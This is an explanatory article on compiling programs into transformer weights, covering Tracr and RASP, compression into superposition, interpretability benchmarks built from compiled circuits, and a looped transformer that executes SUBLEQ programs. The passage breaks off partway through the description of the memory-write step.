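# Compiling programs into transformer weights after Tracr

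## Transformers as program targets, and what Tracr could do by January 2023

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Developers ordinarily obtain these by training, which means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. A weight compiler skips most or all of this training by calculating weights that make a transformer run a given program. Tracr, which Google DeepMind researchers released in January 2023, does this for short programs without loops, such as ones that sort a list or check that brackets balance.

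Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built the Tracr compiler for interpretability research, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs. Researchers seldom know that computation in advance, so they have trouble telling whether a method has found it. A compiled model's weights come from a known program instead of data, so researchers can check a method's findings against the program. Other groups have since used compilation for other purposes, including showing what transformers can compute and, in 2026, running ordinary software inside a language model.

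### The parts a compiler works with

A transformer receives its input as a row of tokens (words, characters or other symbols) and keeps one vector of numbers for each position in the row. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. Because layers only add, a value stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative, and the paper likens the stream's dimensions to memory. The number of dimensions is the model's width. The stream has no preferred axes, so the model behaves the same if the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it are rotated to match. A compiler can therefore reserve dimension 13 for one variable and dimension 14 for another, and build the matrices around that choice.

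Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), where x is the table of residual vectors, with one row per position. The matrix W_QK scores every pair of positions, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then adds A x W_OV to the residual stream. W_QK determines which positions a given position reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies from them and into which dimensions. A programmer can think of this as a lookup in which the current position supplies a query, all positions supply keys, and the head returns the values stored wherever key and query match.

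The MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, applies the same function to each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get hidden units, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the stream. With enough hidden units, it can approximate practically any function of the data at that position, so a compiler puts arithmetic and logic there. A standard transformer layer is attention followed by an MLP, and the number of layers is fixed, so a program must finish in a fixed number of steps.

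### What a weight compiler can produce

A weight compiler is a general procedure for turning programs into weights that execute them, with little or no training. Weights can also be set deliberately without a compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI coding agents write a network's weights directly, with no intermediate language.

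Tracr fixes one program in each model's weights. A model compiled for sorting takes a list as input and sorts it, and a different task requires compiling another model.

An interpreter in weights is more general because its weights encode a machine, which receives the program as input along with the data. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Tracr, puts instructions and memory in the input sequence and runs the instructions by looping 13 layers. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, implements 22 kinds of instruction in 8 layers. Percepta's *Field Notes* describe a computer inside a transformer, announced in March 2026, that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. An interpreter can run a new program without new weights, but running it can take a lot of computation. Turkcan's model uses an entire pass through its layers for each instruction.

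A compiler can also produce a circuit to insert into a host model, which is a language model that has already been trained. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiled a small story generator into 40 layers and placed them in front of the 24 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. The host passes control to the circuit when a user asks for a story. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) had earlier used training for a similar aim, distilling three algorithms into a pretrained model. Compiling for a host means working with an architecture chosen for other purposes, a constraint Tracr did not have.

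### RASP, the source language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. A RASP program manipulates sequences of the same length as the input, starting from `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations, which correspond to the MLP, combine values at the same position. For example, `tokens == "x"` is true wherever the input has an "x", and `indices + 1` adds one to every position number.

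A RASP programmer moves values between positions with `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a square table of true and false entries showing which keys each query picks. For each row of the table, `aggregate` averages the values of another sequence at the picked positions. If the rows of a three-by-three table pick the first position, the first two, and all three, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20]. Together, the two operations represent an attention head that puts equal weight on everything it selects. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the picks in each row.

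A RASP program shows how many layers and attention heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues tested these predictions by training transformers of the predicted sizes, and on seven of eight tasks the best of four runs exceeded 99.5% accuracy. For reversing a sequence, training with one layer instead of the predicted two cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. For sorting, removing a layer lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, because the smaller transformers apparently found another method that exploits the small alphabet. The predictions are therefore upper bounds on the layers and heads needed, and sometimes loose ones. RASP does not predict width, and Weiss and colleagues left calculating the actual weights outside their scope.

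### From program to weights in six steps

The running example in Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what share of the tokens so far, the current one included, are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns it into a transformer as follows.

1. It traces the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the sources, each operation is a node, and the output `frac_prevs` is the end point.
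2. It lists the values that each node can take. Vocabulary and input length are both finite, so every list is finite, though Tracr's simple rules sometimes include values that never occur. `is_x` is 0 or 1, and on inputs of up to four tokens `frac_prevs` is one of seven fractions. The lists matter for storage. A categorical variable takes one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 elsewhere. A numerical variable takes a single dimension and stores its value as a magnitude. Averaging calls for numbers, so `is_x` and `frac_prevs` get one dimension each.
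3. It translates each node on its own, elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An MLP on categorical variables is a lookup table. For numerical variables, the MLP divides the input range into buckets and assigns an output to each. DeepMind's guide to the code points out that none of this needs gradient descent, the usual training method.
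4. It assigns the blocks to layers. `frac_prevs` needs `is_x`, so the MLP must run before the attention head. A layer starts with attention, which pushes the head into the second layer.
5. It lays out the residual stream, giving every variable a subspace of its own, orthogonal to all the others, for the full depth of the network. Up to this point Tracr works in Craft, an intermediate language whose dimensions carry labels such as `tokens:x`.
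6. It converts the Craft model into plain matrices. Blocks that can run in parallel merge into one layer, W_QK splits into a query matrix and a key matrix, W_OV splits in the same way, and the model's depth and width follow from whatever the blocks need.

The result has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embeddings, which consist of categorical codes for the token and its position, plus a constant 1. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x", the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP fills in `is_x`, the second attention layer averages it over the positions so far, and the second MLP does nothing.

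| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention part | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An attention head can only approximate RASP's true-or-false tables because it uses softmax. Tracr gives a score of 1 to every pair of positions that meets the condition and 0 to every other pair, then multiplies all scores by 100. After the softmax, a selected position has e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unselected one, and the selected positions share the weight almost equally. Softmax weights always sum to 1, even in a row that selects nothing, so every input to a compiled model begins with a special marker that can receive the weight. The marker's score before the multiplication is 1/2, which is lower than any selected position's and higher than any unselected one's, so it gets most of the attention only when no other position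 is selected.

The same marker lets a head count the positions it selects. If the marker's score is 1, it gets the same share of attention as each of the w selected positions, so its share is 1/(1 + w). The head outputs this fraction, and the next MLP inverts it to recover w. Tracr's program for sorting distinct numbers uses this method to count, for each number, how many others are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and a second head moves the number there.

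Tracr cannot compile some RASP programs. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "or", and the obvious translation adds their scores. A pair that meets both conditions then scores 2, a pair that meets one scores 1, and after the multiplication by 100 the pairs scoring 2 get all the weight. Lindner and colleagues proved that, when the two selectors use separately stored variables, no other W_QK fixes this unless the selectors have a very restricted form. They removed such combinations from the language, rewrote the programs that used them, and could still compile a solution to every task in the RASP paper.

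### Where Tracr stopped

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer cannot repeat its layers as many times as an input requires. If an algorithm takes one step per input symbol, a Tracr user has to write out all the steps up to some maximum length, and the compiled model needs layers for all of them. Later systems avoid this by running the same layers repeatedly.

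The residual stream's width is the sum of the dimensions all the variables need, because no dimension is reused once its variable is no longer needed. In `frac_prevs`, `is_x` is used only between the first MLP and the second attention layer, yet it occupies a dimension from input to output. Separate dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" are also unnecessary, since the program only checks whether a token is "x". In compression experiments, Lindner and colleagues reduced the program to six dimensions with no loss of performance. Trained models have too few dimensions to keep every value in its own. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear old values from the stream.

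The lookup tables grow even faster. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a string belongs to a vocabulary. With N letters and K possible values for each, a full table needs K^N hidden units in the MLP. For five-letter English strings, that is nearly 12 million, even if the vocabulary has only 10,000 words. The paper's language, also called ALTA, needs one "transition rule" per word, so 10,000. The standard workaround for Tracr's ban on "or" is to merge variables into pairs, which similarly increases the model's width because each pair needs a dimension for every combination of values.

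Finding the shallowest arrangement of blocks is a combinatorial optimisation problem. Tracr uses heuristics, which produce a correct layout but sometimes use more layers than necessary. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a constraint solver instead. Until someone does, the depth of a Tracr model is weak evidence of how many layers its algorithm needs.

Tracr's target architecture also leaves out layer normalization, the step in which a standard transformer rescales the vector at each position before a layer reads it. This suits a compiler that stores numbers as magnitudes, because normalization would multiply each number by a factor that depends on every other variable at the same position, and a later layer would read the wrong value. Elhage and colleagues also set normalization aside, on the grounds that one can fold it into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling, but that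 scaling would still change a stored number. ALTA's compiled models still lacked normalization in 2024. Pretrained language models have it, so anyone compiling into one must work around it. When Chawla and Dhiman widened Qwen's residual stream to make room for their circuit, they had to rescale its normalization weights to keep the original model's computation the same up to rounding.

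## Compressing compiled models until their features overlap (from 2023)

Tracr's models are wider than they need to be and don't look much like trained ones. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions, hoping to get more realistic networks that still ran a known program. The compressed models gave the right answers, but for one of the two programs the researchers studied, compression changed how the model computed them.

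### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is any value that a network represents, such as `is_x` or "this token is a c". Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that partly overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition can work.

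Each of the three features has a two-dimensional vector of length 1, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart. They form the rows of a matrix W: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). To store the feature values x, the network multiplies each vector by its feature's value and adds the results, which gives xW. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's vector. Reading all three at once gives xWWᵀ, where WWᵀ has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. A feature with value 1 therefore adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 1/2 from each of the others.

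| Active features | Readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, makes the reading exact when only one feature is active. When two are active together, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and each reads as 0. Overlap therefore works well for features that are rarely active together. If the three features are active independently, each on 1% of inputs, then about 1% of the inputs with at least one active feature have two or more. If each is active on half of inputs, that share is 57%.

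Overlap depends on the ReLU as much as on the features being rare. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a linear model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A model with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were always active, but it packed in extra ones along overlapping directions as they became rarer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. Two very rare features can share a single dimension almost perfectly if the readout uses a ReLU, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

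### One matrix shared by every layer

Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled model from width D to a smaller width d by training one matrix W with D rows and d columns, which gives each original dimension a direction in the smaller space. When a layer writes a D-dimensional result y, the compressed model adds yW to its d-dimensional residual stream. When a layer reads a stream vector h, it receives hWᵀ, which has D numbers again. The model uses the same W at the input, the output and every layer in between. The weights Tracr computed stay frozen, so training adjusts only 14 × 6 = 84 numbers when compressing `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to six.

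A value of 1 written to dimension i is read back as row i of WWᵀ, a D-by-D matrix of the overlaps between features. (Here W has one row per feature. Lindner and colleagues write the matrix as WᵀW, which fits the convention in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where each feature has a column.) If WWᵀ were the identity matrix, every layer would read exactly what it read before compression, but this is impossible when d is smaller than D because the rank of WWᵀ cannot exceed d. Some features therefore have to overlap or disappear, and training determines which.

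The loss that guides training has two terms, averaged over inputs x:

```
loss    = L_out + L_layer
L_out   = error of the compressed model's output
          against the compiled model's output
L_layer = sum over layers i of (h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x))²
```

L_out is the cross-entropy for categorical outputs and the mean squared error for numerical ones. In L_layer, h_i is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥ_i is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. This term is meant to keep the compressed model close to the original computation at every layer. The two terms have equal weight, and other weightings gave similar results. Training runs for 300,000 steps of 256 inputs each and takes between one and four hours on two processor cores.

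Sharing one W across all layers restricts the compressed model. Each feature keeps the same direction at every depth, so the model cannot easily reuse a dimension once a variable is no longer needed. Lindner and colleagues considered using a different matrix at each layer, or training some of the other weights too. Either would make the model more flexible and perhaps more realistic, but would also let it depart further from the program. No ReLU directly follows the multiplication by Wᵀ, so any interference goes straight into the frozen layers, whose ReLUs and softmaxes were not designed to remove it.

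### What two programs looked like after compression

The `frac_prevs` model can be compressed from 14 dimensions to six without loss, but below six its error grows. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with eight dimensions. The features that the calculation depends on (the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and the output `frac_prevs`) mostly have their own directions, and the unneeded input dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" are gone. That leaves at most eleven features in eight dimensions, and much of the overlap is among the position codes. This overlap does little harm because each token has only one position, so two position codes are never active together.

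The dimensions for "x" and `is_x` also partly overlap, even though the program needs both. They carry nearly the same information, except that `is_x` stays empty until the first MLP fills it in. The toy models of 2022 had no multi-step computation, so they could not show a variable overlapping with the one it is computed from.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce dimensions, gives a different result because it keeps the directions along which the data vary most, whether or not the model uses them. If all letters are equally common, "this token is an a" varies as much as "this token is an x", so the method does not favor the second, which is the one the model needs. Lindner and colleagues' training drops "a" because losing it does not hurt the output.

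The second program, Tracr's `sort_unique`, sorts distinct numbers and stores each number's place in the sorted list as `target_pos`. After compression, the model sorts with nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed at about 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the compiled model stores as a categorical (one-hot) variable and the compressed model appears to store as a single number.

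An attention head can use a number to find a position. If it scores position k for a token with target t as tk − k²/2, the score is highest where k equals t. So the compressed model can still sort correctly, but someone who treats the RASP program as the ground truth will look for a one-hot code that is no longer there, and would mark an interpretability method wrong for correctly reporting a numerical code. The encoding changed even though only one matrix was trainable and the loss penalised differences at every layer. Matching a program's answers, even on every input, is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model still runs the program.

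### Benchmarks with an enforced circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train new transformers from scratch instead of projecting compiled weights. They point out that projection does not change a model's structure, so a component that is all zeros in the Tracr model stays all zeros. In training, they use the compiled model to specify which component must compute what.

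The method relies on interchange interventions. The experimenter runs a model on one input, but replaces one component's output with that component's output on another input. Suppose a network for `frac_prevs` receives "x a c x", and the experimenter replaces the output of its first MLP with the output for "a a c x". If that MLP computes `is_x`, the later layers should receive values that mark only the last token as "x", and the network should output 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Training penalises the network whenever its output differs from the compiled model's output under the same swap.

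An earlier form of this training intervened only on components that had a counterpart in the program. The other components could still end up doing part of the computation, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. Their strict version adds a penalty when swapping the output of a component outside the circuit changes the answer. A third loss term encourages correct answers when there is no intervention. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until every swap of either kind gave the expected answer on held-out data.

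Of the collection's 86 models, 85 implement Tracr circuits. The other implements a circuit that researchers had proposed for the language task of identifying which of two named people is the indirect object. The models have up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, which gives circuit-finding methods irrelevant heads to reject. The models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained models. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the behavior of a circuit-finding method called ACDC on ordinary models was also closer to its behavior on these models than to its behavior on Tracr models.

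The benchmark revealed differences between methods that earlier tests could not separate. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). The basic version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of interventions from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found very small gradients in them, which handicap methods that rely on gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded.

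Strict training restores the answer key only down to the level of whole attention heads and MLPs. A swap replaces everything a component writes, so a network would pass whether it stored `target_pos` as a number or as a one-hot code. There is some doubt even at that level, because some answers changed when Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of components outside the circuit to zero. They take this as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts a network in states it never normally reaches.

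Most of the programs came from *TracrBench*, a set of 121 RASP programs with compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) built it because writing RASP by hand is slow. They asked language models to write the programs and checked each attempt in five steps, including running the program and its compiled weights on 1,000 inputs. GPT-4-turbo, the best model of the time by this measure, solved 57 of 101 test tasks (56%) when allowed five attempts at each, compared with 96% for the same tasks in Python. People wrote the missing programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the set for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. A method that works on trained transformers should also work on Tracr's sparse, tidy weights, but success on Tracr's weights is only weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones.

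Decompilers, which recover a program from weights, show how much easier compiled weights are to read than trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model on pairs of Tracr weights and RASP programs. It recovered the exact program in more than 30% of test cases and a functionally equivalent one in more than 70%. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports recovering simple programs from small trained transformers that generalise to longer inputs than they saw in training. The same procedure fails on transformers that do not generalise this way.

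InterpBench's models are more realistic than Tracr's in most respects, but not in superposition. Each model performs a single task and, according to Gupta and colleagues, has too few features to show superposition. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the method to models in which several known circuits share one MLP. Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted neurons that take part in several unrelated tasks, but they were not certain they had succeeded.

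### When one algorithm leaves no room for overlap

A single compiled algorithm may be a poor candidate for superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed Tracr models for reversing and sorting sequences, and added the ReLU that Lindner and colleagues had left out. To estimate how many features each model used, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into parts, and measured each part's share of the total activity. The number of "effective features" is e^H, where H is the entropy of these shares. Four parts with equal shares count as four effective features, but four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2.

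The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model has about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks ended up with the same numbers of effective features. Most of the dimensions Tracr gives these models are therefore unnecessary, and a compiler could remove them without any superposition. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the models further, the number of effective features fell along with the number of dimensions, never exceeding it, and eventually the models stopped working.

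Bereska and colleagues think the reason is that these algorithms use most of their features on every input, so overlapping features would constantly interfere. This may not be the whole explanation, because one-hot codes are sparse by design and Lindner and colleagues saw position codes overlap in `frac_prevs`. That overlap is compatible with Bereska and colleagues' result, since directions can overlap without the number of effective features exceeding the number of dimensions. Bereska and colleagues call their experiments exploratory, and their count of effective features depends on how they train the autoencoder.

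Even if one program uses all its variables at once, a network could still save space by holding many programs and running only a few at a time. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works out how many would fit. It embeds T small circuits, each an MLP d neurons wide, in one large MLP D neurons wide, and assumes that at most z circuits are active on any input. It copies each small neuron onto several large neurons, and any two circuits share at most one large neuron per small neuron. The post finds that about D²/(z²d²) circuits fit, ignoring logarithmic factors, if errors must stay small on every input.

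With D = 1,000 and d = 10, giving each circuit its own neurons would fit 100 circuits. The formula allows about 10,000 if one is active at a time, 400 if five are, and 100 if ten are, so sharing no longer helps at ten. The construction assumes that inactive circuits do not respond to small disturbances. The largest errors appear only from the second layer on, when noise that leaked into inactive circuits flows back into active ones. A toy model with one layer can therefore easily fail to show the main difficulty. An earlier post miscalculated how these errors grow.

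### How many new features a layer can compute

In theory, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, provided only a fixed number are active at once. Computing new features from the stored ones requires a much wider layer than storing them does.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair among m features. The obvious design needs about m²/2 neurons, one per pair, each computing ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1). Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the neurons connected to both.

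Suppose ten neurons connect to both feature 1 and feature 2, and one of them also connects to feature 5. If features 1 and 2 are active, all ten neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If features 1 and 5 are active, nine neurons output 0 and one outputs 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. With few active features and enough neurons, such errors stay below any chosen limit.

The number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log m if each feature arrives on its own input, and roughly as √m if the features arrive already in superposition. These growth rates apply to very large m and can't be used to estimate the size of a practical model. Shi and colleagues note that the power of the logarithm is 8, and that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features.

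For deeper computations, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that push each feature back towards 0 or 1. They estimate that a network of width d can then imitate logical circuits about d^1.5 wide on all but a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues call the supporting argument a proof sketch.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit relevant to weight compilers. They consider a fixed architecture whose parameters determine which list of m′ ANDs it computes, much as a compiler turns each program into different weights for the same kind of network. Different lists need different parameter settings. The same m′ ANDs can be listed in m′! orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, enough to fill a square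 matrix of eight-bit weights about 1,500 neurons wide. In general, a network with a few layers of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features for such a family of tasks.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, gives exact answers, and can run many times in sequence without accumulating errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the network's capacity, which is higher than Hänni and colleagues' d^1.5, to thresholding after every stage.

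The limit applies to families of functions and does not rule out a small implementation of any one function. Hänni and colleagues' layer computes all pairs with fewer neurons than n²/log n would seem to allow, but it only has to compute that one function, so its parameters don't have to specify which function to compute. A compiled program with a regular structure may also have a small implementation. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) examines how many features can be stored before the ANDs computed by a layer of fixed width become unreliable. This number grows exponentially with the width divided by the number of active features, and computing the ANDs reduces this capacity no more than reading the features does. However, the capacity depends heavily on the neurons' bias. Putting the bias at the midpoint reduces the capacity to its fourth root, so a million features would become about 32.

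None of these constructions shows that training would find them. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which two are active on average. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network computed all 100 about equally well. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect. Lindner and colleagues' compression uses squared error to match the layers, so a different exponent might also change which features overlap there.

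Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, each neuron responds to 10 to 12 inputs, and the output weights approximately invert the input weights. When they moved the activity from one input onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. They also built such a network without training its individual weights, by giving each input a set of five neurons, keeping the overlaps between sets small, and filling in the weights from three fitted numbers. Its loss was 12% higher than the trained network's, while a network that computes half of the functions and ignores the rest had about 28 times the trained network's loss.

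## A looped transformer that executes one-instruction programs (2023)

A Tracr model runs its program once, from the first layer to the last, so a longer computation needs more layers. A looped transformer takes its own output as its next input, so the same layers can run as many times as the computation requires. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Angeliki Giannou, Shashank Rajput and colleagues worked out weights that make a looped transformer behave like a very small computer. The weights implement an interpreter, and the program it runs is part of the input.

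### A computer with one instruction

The computer's only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) names two memory addresses and one place in the program:

```
mem[b] = mem[b] − mem[a]
if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c
otherwise, go to the next instruction
```

Programmers build other operations from SUBLEQ instructions. Subtracting a cell from itself sets it to zero, and subtracting a cell that holds −1 adds 1. If cell z holds 0, SUBLEQ(z, z, c) always jumps to c. To add x to y, a programmer subtracts x from z, which leaves −x in z, and then subtracts z from y.

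Farhad Mavaddat and Behrooz Parhami showed in 1988 that one instruction of this type is enough to express any computer program, given unlimited memory. Giannou and colleagues prove it again for their own version by translating programs for a Minsky machine, a simple universal computer whose registers hold non-negative integers. A Minsky machine has two instructions. One adds 1 to a register, which takes a single SUBLEQ. The other subtracts 1 from a register unless the register is zero, in which case it jumps. That takes two SUBLEQs: the first subtracts 0 and jumps if the register is zero, and the second subtracts 1. (The published translation uses five, because it also covers negative registers.)

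The 2023 machine keeps its program separate from its data. *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (2011) describes the usual design, in which instructions and data share one infinite array of integers, so a program can rewrite its own instructions. To go through a list, for instance, it can add 1 to an address inside an instruction and run that instruction again on the next cell. A program for the 2023 machine can't do this and can use only the cells whose addresses it spells out, so handling a longer list requires a longer program. Shaw and colleagues later removed this restriction in their ALTA interpreter.

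### The input as program, memory and scratchpad

The input is a table of numbers in which each column is one position's residual vector. Its columns hold a scratchpad for calculation, the memory, and the commands. Here is a small example with eight columns, a one-column scratchpad, and four-bit integers.

| Address | Part | Contents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scratchpad | Program counter = 5 |
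| 1 | Memory | 0 |
| 2 | Memory | −1 |
| 3 | Memory | 2 |
| 4 | Memory | 3 |
| 5 | Command | SUBLEQ(3, 4, 7) |
| 6 | Command | SUBLEQ(1, 1, 5) |
| 7 | Command | SUBLEQ(1, 2, 7) |

The program counter is the address of the next command. Command 5 subtracts cell 3 from cell 4 and goes to command 7 if the result is zero or negative. Command 6 always jumps back to command 5. The program therefore starts with 3 and keeps subtracting 2 until the result is no longer positive. Command 7, the standard ending, subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps to itself. Every pass after that leaves the table unchanged, so whoever runs the loop can stop.

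Addresses are binary numbers with −1 in place of 0, so address 5, or 101 in binary, becomes (+1, −1, +1). With n columns, an address takes log₂ n dimensions, which is three for eight columns and about 20 for a million. Tracr's one-hot position codes would take one dimension per column, or eight and a million dimensions respectively.

The machine stores integers with the same ±1 bits, in two's complement, the format ordinary computers use. The top bit of a four-bit number counts as −8, so 3 is 0011 and −1 is 1111 when written with 0s and 1s. With N bits per integer, the machine handles values from −2^(N−1) + 1 to 2^(N−1) − 1.

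Each column has 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1 entries, which makes 37 in the example:

- 9 for a command, which consists of three addresses
- 4 for the contents of a memory cell
- 8 for the two numbers in the current subtraction
- 9 for the scratchpad's copy of the current command
- 3 for the program counter
- 3 for the column's own address
- 1 for an indicator bit b, which is 1 in the scratchpad and 0 elsewhere

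Most of these entries are zero in most columns. The count leaves out temporary space for copying.

### Reading from an address

The transformer first copies command 5 into the scratchpad. One attention head finds the command by comparing addresses. Its query and key matrices are identical, and both add a column's pointer entry to its own-address entry. Memory and command columns have no pointer, so their sum is their own address, such as the code for 3 in column 3. The scratchpad column has no address entry, so its sum is the pointer, which is the code for 5.

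The score of two codes is their dot product. Three matching bits give 3, and every bit that differs lowers the score by 2. The softmax then gives each column a weight proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ is a constant that sharpens attention. Giannou and colleagues call λ the temperature, although most of the literature uses that word for 1/λ. These are the scores for the scratchpad's query:

| Column | Code | Score | Weight relative to a match |
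|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | + − + | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | − − + | 1 | e^(−2λ) |
| 2 | − + − | −3 | e^(−6λ) |
| 3 | − + + | −1 | e^(−4λ) |
| 4 | + − − | 1 | e^(−2λ) |
| 5 | + − + | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | + + − | −1 | e^(−4λ) |
| 7 | + + + | 1 | e^(−2λ) |

Column 5 matches because it has the right address, and the scratchpad matches itself because its key is the same pointer. If λ is large, each receives half of the attention, so the head returns the average of the scratchpad's old contents and the contents it should now hold. It writes this average to temporary rows.

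The MLP in the same layer turns the average into a copy. Write s for an old entry in the scratchpad, v for the corresponding entry in column 5, and t = (s + v)/2 for their average. The MLP computes

```
s_new = s + ReLU(C(b − 1) + 2t − 2s)
          − ReLU(C(b − 1) − 2t + 2s)
```

where C is a constant larger than any difference that can occur. In the scratchpad, b is 1 and the C terms vanish. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the formula becomes s + 2t − 2s = 2t − s, which is v. If the old bit was −1 and the new one is +1, for example, the average is 0 and the formula gives −1 + 0 + 2 = +1. In every other column b is 0, both ReLUs receive a large negative number, and nothing changes. The MLP also clears the temporary rows for the next use.

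The copy is exact only if no attention leaks to the wrong columns. In the example, 18% of the scratchpad query's attention goes to wrong columns when λ = 1, but only 0.007% when λ = 5. Most of the leaked attention goes to addresses that differ from the correct one by one bit, each of which gets e^(−2λ) times the weight of a match. A 20-bit address has 20 such neighbours and a three-bit address has three, so a memory of a million cells leaks only about seven times as much as one of eight cells.

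The paper's error analysis is more cautious. It uses a gap of 1 between a match and the best wrong score, although two ±1 codes always differ by at least 2, and it allows for all n columns being near misses. The resulting condition is λ > ln(Gdn³/ε), where G bounds the size of the entries, d is the number of rows and ε is the acceptable error. For an ε of 0.01, this formula gives a λ of about 14.5 in the example, although direct calculation shows that 6 is enough.

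### Writing the result back

Attention works in both directions here. When the scratchpad's pointer is 4, the scratchpad attends half to column 4, and column 4 attends half to the scratchpad. Both columns end up with the same average, so a write can use the same attention weights as a read. The only difference is in the MLP, which must now change the memory column and leave the scratchpad alone. If m is the old entry in memory,

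```
m_new = m + ReLU(−Cb + 2t − 2m)
          − ReLU(−Cb − 2t + 2m)
```

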